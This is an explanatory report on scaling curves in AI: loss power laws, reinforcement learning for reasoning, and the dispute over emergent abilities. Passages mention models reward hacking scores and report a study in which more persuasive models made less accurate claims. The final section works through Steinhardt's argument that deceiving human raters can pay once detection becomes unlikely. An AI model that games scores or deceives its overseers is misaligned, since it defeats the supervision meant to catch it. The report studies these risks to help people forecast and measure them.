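# Scaling curves beyond loss: tracking reasoning depth, tool use and deception across generations of AI models

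## Loss curves and what else can be plotted

A scaling curve plots a measured property of AI models against the resources used to build them or against their release dates. The best-known scaling curves plot the prediction error, or loss, of language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. This error falls so regularly as developers spend more on training that they can forecast it before they commit to an expensive run. People who use or regulate these models mostly want to know other things, such as how long a chain of reasoning a model can complete, how well it uses tools like a web browser or a code interpreter, and whether it can mislead people or tends to. One proposal is to plot these properties directly across generations of models.

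### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it (often billions of them), to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives an error of 4.6. Loss is the average of these errors over a body of text, and lower is better. With base-two logarithms, loss is measured in bits, which the newsletter Interconnects, in *How scaling changes model behavior*, explains as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to arrive at the next word.

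Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations.

The basic scaling law links the two quantities:

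E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here F is the compute, E the loss, α a constant that sets the height of the curve, and β the exponent that sets how fast it falls. Kaplan and colleagues estimated β at about 0.05 for optimally allocated compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. The law is a straight line on log-log axes, which is much of its appeal for extrapolation.

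The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They also concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model and only a little for more data, and the field followed this advice for two years. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model and data should grow equally. With ten times the compute, they recommended making each about 3.2 times larger, whereas the earlier advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but over four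 times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor: loss = L∞ + A/N^a + B/D^b, for N parameters and D tokens. The floor, L∞, is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Tenfold compute therefore shrinks only the part of the loss above the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fitting a straight line to data with a floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the power law as a middle stretch, after an early plateau where the model has too little data to do better than guess. So even the most regular curve in the field is an empirical fit over a range, and both its floor and its slope can change when the data or the training method change.

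A loss curve doesn't show how a given drop in loss will change a model's behaviour. Interconnects illustrates this with an example from chip manufacturing. If a job has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36.8% of the time, but at 99.99% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time. Similarly, a tiny gain per token could turn a test that looks impossible into one that looks solved. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired, and neither assumption is safe for a model that can check its own work. Still, it explains how a smooth loss curve and a sudden change in ability can both be real. The philosopher Havlík (2025) goes further in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* and argues that nobody can derive a network's abilities from its parts, so the only way to discover them is to train the network and look.

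### What happens after pretraining

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. It includes instruction tuning, where the model trains on requests paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither stage is meant to lower loss on ordinary text.

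Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has mainly produced better chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. Users could already get a model to write these steps with a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step". In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* presented o1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to write long and useful chains of thought. On the AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking on each problem.

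The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its recipe in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It took a model straight from pretraining and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a simple program checked the final result and the format, and training favoured the answers that scored above their group's average. Over 10,400 steps, AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer. Part of the rise was a jump at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length. The change of setting produced that jump, which matters when plotting abilities.

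All of this took place at one point on the pretraining loss curve, and it took little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the reinforcement learning at 3.75% of DeepSeek's pretraining compute, and reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. SemiAnalysis says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's pretrained base. If so, some 18 months of OpenAI's flagship models would land on a single point of a pretraining loss plot.

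Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, but of another shape. Khatri and colleagues measured the share of held-out maths problems a model solves, a number that cannot pass 100%, and found that an S-shaped curve fits better than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted on the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the next 50,000. However, the ceiling depends on the training method, and a fix to the numerical precision of one layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast made for one developer's method therefore may not carry over to another's, or to the same developer's next one.

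Pretraining loss is still relevant. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of small chess-playing models, found that pretraining loss predicts well how a model will perform after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The loss curve may therefore be a good measure of the model before reinforcement learning, while leaving out how much of that training the developer then does and what it is meant to teach.

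### Choosing the horizontal axis

An ability needs something to be plotted against, and the usual candidates are compute, model size and release date.

Compute is the best horizontal axis when one team trains a whole family of models by one recipe and varies only the budget. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) then follows a simple law in the training budget, with no need to predict loss first. Their result holds for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Released models share neither a fixed ratio nor a single recipe, and often no compute figure is available. The research organisation Epoch AI, in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes that compute data are much scarcer for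 closed models, especially recent ones. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* relied partly on high benchmark scores to find models that might have used more than 10^25 operations. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but if an analyst infers a model's compute from its scores and then plots its scores against that compute, the curve is partly circular.

It is also unclear which compute to count. A large model may write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the small model's total should then include the large one's. Compute used at the time of answering also affects scores. With the same training compute, o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model picked among 1,000 attempts.

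Model size is easier to state but a worse guide. Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla and performs worse. Plotting against size mixes the effects of a model's capacity and its training length, and Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers tend to train smaller models for longer than their formula recommends. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so they have two sizes, total and active, and whoever plots them has to choose one.

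Many charts of AI progress use release date because it is public for nearly every model. But a trend over time combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms, new data, better tools around the model, and commercial timing. It also depends on which models are included. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. A curve against date can show how fast the field moved over some period, but it cannot by itself show why, and without knowing why, there is little reason to expect the same slope next year.

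Plotting scores by model generation, meaning the successive main releases of one developer, also combines the effects of several changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. But GPT-5 probably took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had moved its effort into post-training on a smaller model. Performance on many useful tasks still went up. A new generation usually brings new data too, and nobody outside the company can change one factor at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the difference in scores.

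The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen base model and a Gemma base model the same reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. There does not seem to be a single "effect of reinforcement learning" that one could subtract from a generation's gains.

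### Capability and propensity

The vertical axis needs as much care, because it can show either a capability, which is what a model can do when asked, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. The distinction rarely matters for arithmetic but is central for deception. A model may be able to write a convincing lie on request yet hardly ever lie in ordinary use, or it may mislead users often but clumsily.

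Capabilities and propensities call for opposite methods of testing. To measure a capability, testers try to get the model's best performance by giving it good prompts, suitable tools and a generous budget, which is known as elicitation. METR, for example, tries out each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software around it and fixes spurious failures before the real test begins. Elicitation would ruin a measurement of propensity, which requires leaving the model alone in conditions like those of real use. Propensities can also distort capability scores. METR has to search its results for reward hacks, cases where a model got the points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct them by hand. There is also no reason to expect a propensity to rise or fall steadily with scale, since developers train directly for and against particular tendencies.

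This report often uses two summary measures. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. A capability index, such as Epoch AI's, is a single score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

There are four main positions on what to plot. The first is that loss is enough, because abilities follow it closely enough to be forecast from it. The second is that each ability needs its own curve, because reasoning, tool use and deception can diverge from loss and from each other. The third is that a single well-made index captures nearly all there is to track, because most abilities rise together. The fourth and most sceptical is that no existing scale, for one ability or for all of them, has units sound enough to support claims about rates of progress.

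## The case that loss already predicts abilities

The simplest of these positions holds that the loss curve is enough to forecast abilities. Lower loss means that a model gives more probability to the right next token, and every answer it writes is a string of tokens. Abilities should therefore improve steadily as loss falls, and those that seem to arrive suddenly only look that way because of how they are scored. If a test gives no credit until the whole answer is right, scores can stay near zero while the model improves, then rise sharply. On this view, a forecaster should extrapolate the loss, which is smooth, and convert it into a test score at the end. Whether abilities can appear without warning matters for safety as well as planning, since one of them might be dangerous.

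### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. They plotted eight tests against training compute for five families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems that included adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

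One of the eight cases shows that people can easily misread a flat performance curve. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later passed the test without a major change in design.

Wei and colleagues had already considered that the scoring method might explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, they measured loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because some of the jumps came on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and because the falling loss didn't predict the scale at which a score would start to rise sharply.

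In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explains nearly everything. Suppose that loss per token, L, falls smoothly as models grow. A loss of L means that the model gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−L). If an answer needs n tokens, and errors are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^n = e^(−nL)

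For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance of getting a token right rises by about a quarter, while the chance of getting an answer right rises more than eightfold. A model with a lower p of 0.50 would get about one answer in a thousand right. It would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, because the test would be too short to detect such a small ability.

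Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they rescored the models' answers to arithmetic problems by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens, instead of all-or-nothing accuracy, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent, but accuracy did fall with answer length in about the way the formula predicts.

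"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that was the source of many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give a 1 or a 0. For the LaMDA models, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, again produced smooth curves. Deliberately choosing a sharp enough metric also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

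The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, remains discontinuous under the new metrics. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on that statistic, too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

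*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points, and scored each on a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token. The scores still fell into two clusters, one for training runs that had learned the skill and one for runs that hadn't, with few in between. Because the measure was continuous, no choice of threshold had created the gap. A developer who trains a large model once gets a single draw from such a distribution.

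### Forecasting in two steps

If the jumps come from the conversion of loss into scores, a forecaster can model the conversion. The usual method first fits a curve from compute to loss, using cheap models, and then fits a second curve from loss to accuracy. The second curve is normally a sigmoid, an S-shape such as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, b + a is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. A score that has barely left the floor can then carry a forecast of a steep rise, because the loss beneath it is still falling on schedule.

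*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method before training its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations and forecast how a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive. However, to fit the sigmoid, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute than the small ones, so the second step extrapolated less far than the first. The loss was also measured on the correct answers to ARC Challenge itself. This version therefore needs a separate loss and sigmoid for every test, whereas general pretraining loss would be one number for all abilities.

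OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of an ability. Before GPT-4's training ended, the company registered predictions of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute. This skips the middle step and goes directly from compute to a transformed score. But the arithmetic of p^n suggests why the transformation works: if the chance of success is e^(−nL), then minus its logarithm is nL, which is just the loss multiplied by the length of the answer. A power law in one would give a power law in the other.

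OpenAI split the problems into six groups by difficulty and found its predictions very accurate for the group it plotted and nearly as accurate for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires every small model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore cannot predict abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones Wei and colleagues were worried about.

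### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against loss. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same data, tokenizer and network design, and tested them on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with equal loss got equal scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This is probably the strongest single finding in favour of the view that loss predicts abilities.

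In the same experiment, scores on eight of the benchmarks rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two versions of a maths word-problem set), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues checked whether smoother metrics would remove this threshold on the two exams. The probability of the correct choice stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 that comes from giving all four options equal probability. A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers while still not knowing the right ones. A smooth Brier curve, like the one for LaMDA, therefore doesn't by itself show that a model was getting better at the task.

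Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. Loss then explains when an ability appeared, but only after the fact. Someone who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 would have had four flat lines and no reason to expect them to bend at 2.2.

### How often the forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

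That figure doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable, because Lourie and colleagues counted sudden take-offs as failures, though a sigmoid might capture some of them, and relied on other people's models and test settings. Those settings matter a lot. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave a clean curve in one group's experiments and a curve that changed direction in another's, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study mainly because the models' losses were too close together. Still, anyone using loss to forecast performance on a new task first has to establish that the task scales predictably.

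Accuracy can also be forecast directly from compute, without the two-step method's prediction of loss, and in one comparison this worked better. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both kinds of forecast on models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested them on models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The direct forecasts had an average error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step forecasts. Because loss and accuracy were tightly linked in their data, they attribute the difference to small errors in the predicted loss, which grow when they pass through the sigmoid.

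Forecasts also get less reliable as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict the pass rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from models trained with less compute, and got useful forecasts only from those within about a factor of 100. OpenAI managed a useful forecast across a factor of 1,000 for GPT-4, with full control over how it trained the smaller models.

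Even the rule that equal loss means equal ability has exceptions. *Nexus* (2026) presents a change to the training procedure that leaves pretraining loss nearly unchanged but improves results on downstream tests, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Lower loss usually went with better downstream results, but in some groups of models it went with worse ones. Du and colleagues had noted that they didn't vary training algorithms, and these results suggest that the omission mattered.

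### What reinforcement learning does to the link

When GPT-4 came out, post-training gave little reason to doubt that loss predicts abilities. OpenAI reported that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. That training was meant to make the model helpful and well behaved. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has a much larger effect, as DeepSeek's AIME results showed, so models with the same pretraining loss can get very different scores.

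Reinforcement learning raises scores by shifting probability among the outputs a model might produce. If a pretrained model finds the right method in one attempt out of 20, reinforcement learning can make that method its usual one without changing how well the model predicts an ordinary web page.

The formula p^n also fails for long chains of thought, because it assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. Reasoning models can detect a mistake and go back, and at most points in an argument many different sentences would work equally well. Loss on one reference answer doesn't measure a model's ability to recover from mistakes or account for the other sentences that would work.

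There is also less reason to expect a tidy scaling law for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data, which change as the model does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary training environments. A model's score just before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably predict its final score either. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra rounds of fine-tuning on the same examples can raise a model's score before reinforcement learning but lower its final score. With Qwen3 models, much better scores before reinforcement learning made no difference to the scores after it.

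One fallback is to forecast the upper limit of performance instead of a typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) groups models by pretraining compute and estimates the best performance in each group, regardless of how developers did the post-training. The limit may be a more realistic target, but it can rise when somebody finds a better method.

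### When only the finished task counts

Even if the metric explanation is entirely right and every jump has a smooth curve underneath, it's unclear how reassuring that should be. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and a program that is 95% correct may not run. Havlík notes that the dispute over metrics is partly about what it means to master a task. For many tasks all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate, and a jump in the score then reflects a real jump in usefulness, whatever its cause.

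The smooth curve can still serve as a warning if it lets someone predict when models will start to complete whole tasks, but this prediction gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of success at each step at 0.99, give or take 0.005. The chance of finishing a ten-step task is then between 86% and 95%, but for a 100-step task it is between 22% and 61%, a range too wide to be of much use.

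The way errors cluster matters as much as their number. A model that gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers will get 35% of the answers fully right if its errors are independent. It will get 90% fully right if all its errors fall in one answer out of ten, and none if it makes exactly one mistake in every answer. The error rate per token is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to predict how many answers will be fully right. Forecasting finished work from a smooth metric also requires knowing how errors cluster and how often the model repairs them, and the only way to find out is to run the model on whole tasks.

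### The best recent defence

The loss view has a better answer on reinforcement learning than one might expect. Shen and colleagues, whose chess models showed that pretraining loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning, ran 36 combinations of the two stages on models of up to a billion parameters. They summarised the results as

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C₀)

where L is pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, which depends on the model's size N and its number of pretraining tokens T. The rank correlation between loss and final score was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot. So more reinforcement learning made loss a better guide to which model would come out ahead. They found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained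 on mathematics. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) points the same way: models that solved more maths problems within a given number of attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more after it.

Loss is therefore still useful to a forecaster, but reinforcement learning adds a second quantity that the forecaster must know. However, the experiments applied one reinforcement learning recipe to every model, whereas rival developers use different recipes and different amounts. The result also held mainly for success on a single attempt. When Shen and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute.

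The broadest defence comes from a former critic. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the unreliability of scaling laws for loss to poor tuning. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each model size, but 256 combinations gave an accurate one, starting from models of just 4 million parameters. They still accept that many abilities are hard to predict, but their working assumption, based on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, is that models with the same loss and pretraining data have the same abilities.

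A single laboratory can easily meet the condition about data by comparing two network designs on the same text. The condition fails for successive generations of released models because their developers change the data each time. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models' loss on one public body of text, with a correction for their different tokenizers, but the result can depend on which text is chosen. In the 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using questions about conversations. The RedPajama models did better when models were compared at equal loss on ordinary web text, but the C4 models did better when they were compared at equal loss on computer code.

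## The case for a separate curve for each ability

People who want a separate curve for each ability mostly accept that loss falls predictably, but they object that loss is an average over many abilities, and the ones that matter for safety may affect very few of the words in that average. Post-training can also raise one ability while leaving others roughly where they were. A warning is useful only if it comes before an ability is dangerous, so someone has to measure the ability while it is still weak.

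### A smooth average over uneven abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic made this case early, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They pointed out that developers could forecast a large model's loss on broad text but not what the model would be able to do. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

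GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that arithmetic improves more smoothly if the score counts wrong tokens. That weakens the claim that the ability appeared suddenly, but not the case for tracking it separately, because counting wrong tokens on addition problems still produces a separate curve for addition.

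Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a mechanism by which abrupt learning could produce a smooth loss curve. They suppose that knowledge comes in discrete skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that text calls for the k-th most common skill with probability

p_k ∝ k^(−(s+1))

where s sets how quickly skills get rarer. Larger models learn more skills, starting with the most common. Adding up the cost of the skills that a model still lacks gives the loss after it has learned the first n:

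L_n = L∞ + c × n^(−s)

where L∞ is the floor and c is a constant. The loss follows a power law in the number of skills, even though each skill arrives all at once.

To check this, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle, some far more common than others. In each version, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. The average loss fell smoothly with more data or larger networks, but each version went abruptly from unsolved to solved. In Pythia, a family of language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. So a smooth average can hide many jumps, but it's unclear how many of a language model's abilities appear suddenly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the theory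 treats skills as independent and largely ignores how some build on others.

Similar jumps occur within a single training run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss by example and by the direction in which training moved the parameters, then groups examples that improved at the same time. When a model was learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions. Splitting the loss by direction as well also identified the skill of carrying.

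Even defenders of loss accept part of this argument. Lourie and colleagues (2026) report that the curves linking loss to performance differ greatly between tasks, so forecasting performance from loss also requires a separate curve for each task.

### Abilities that depend on few words

Learning a rare ability can have very little effect on a model's average loss. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss then falls by 0.00003. For a model with a loss of 2, on a curve with the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, about 0.03% more compute would produce the same drop, so nobody could detect the new ability from the loss curve.

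The same problem arises within a single text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a model's average loss on an input can get arbitrarily close to zero while the model still makes confident mistakes. If a model predicts all but one of 10,000 tokens almost perfectly and gives the remaining token, perhaps the dose in a prescription, a probability of 1%, its average loss is about 0.0005.

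Reasoning may depend on few tokens too. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models with up to 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on a set of maths problems. Given the same preceding text, the two versions had different most likely next tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain. At those positions, the trained model's top token was nearly always among the original's five most likely.

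When Akgül and colleagues corrected the original model at every one of these positions, it matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it had to, because correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's own answer. A better test used the trained model's choice wherever the original model's prediction was uncertain, whether or not the two disagreed. This applied to between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It recovered the whole gain for one of the four pairs of models and nearly all of it for another, and it improved the other two substantially. A large gain in maths can therefore come from a small share of tokens, while an average over all tokens mostly reflects the others.

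### What post-training moves

Persuasion is a good test of whether post-training can change an ability that matters for safety. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion.

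However, two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, even though Hackenburg and colleagues assumed they were equal in scale and differed only in post-training. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5, which is probably several times larger. A forecast based on pretraining compute would not have predicted either result.

The team also made models more persuasive by training a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds and having it choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The selection step didn't change the small model's parameters, so its loss stayed the same. The study didn't test whether other abilities stayed the same, but it found that methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

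*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* covers a wider range of abilities, combining about 5,000 existing sets of model scores with more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it estimates a boundary that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed. Models with only pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. The same models scored well below it on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

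The study then tested whether a boundary fitted to one period still held in the next. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models scored above the boundary on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

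A forecaster with one curve from compute to scores would therefore have done well on most of these benchmarks and badly on mathematical reasoning. But the later periods each lasted one quarter, so "stable" here means stable over a few months. The rise on MMLU-Pro shows that a benchmark can look stable from one quarter to the next and still change a lot over several years. Part of that rise may come from developers training small models on more text, since the estimate holds model size fixed but not compute.

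### A warning that comes early enough

If post-training can move an ability quickly, it helps to know in advance which abilities to watch. Jacob Steinhardt's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) offers two principles for predicting which abilities will emerge. The first is that an ability that would help lower training loss will probably emerge in future, even if there's little sign of it now. The second is that as models get larger and train on more and better data, complex strategies tend to replace simple ones.

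Arithmetic fits the first principle, because some of the text that models learn to predict contains sums. Chain of thought fits the second. Writing out intermediate steps helped large models but made small ones worse, because mistakes in the steps led them to wrong answers. The first principle uses loss to predict which abilities will appear, but not when. It also applies to a very wide range of abilities, since learning almost any pattern in text would lower the loss a little. Steinhardt acknowledged that a predicted ability might never appear, because loss could stop falling first or other abilities could account for the fall. The principles are probably most useful for listing abilities that should be measured.

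Steinhardt's main example was deception, which he defined as fooling or manipulating a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better reward. The definition doesn't require intent. He expected longer conversations and more data from human raters to favour deception, since both give a model more information about what a particular person will believe or fail to check.

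He also explained why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose raters give a good honest answer 6 out of 7, a deceptive answer 6.5 if they don't notice the deception, and 1 if they do. If p is the chance of escaping notice, the expected rating for deceiving is

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p

This is more than 6 only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Raising a model's chance of success from 90% to 92% is therefore enough to make deceiving earn a better rating than being honest.

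In this example, a curve of how often models deceive would stay at zero while their ability to deceive rose from 20% to 90%. Only a curve of their ability would give warning, several generations ahead. Steinhardt noted that the real change would be less abrupt, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. The threshold also depends on ratings he made up, and would fall to 83% if raters gave undetected deception a 7. The example explains why capability and propensity need separate curves, but only direct tests of deception can show whether models behave this way.

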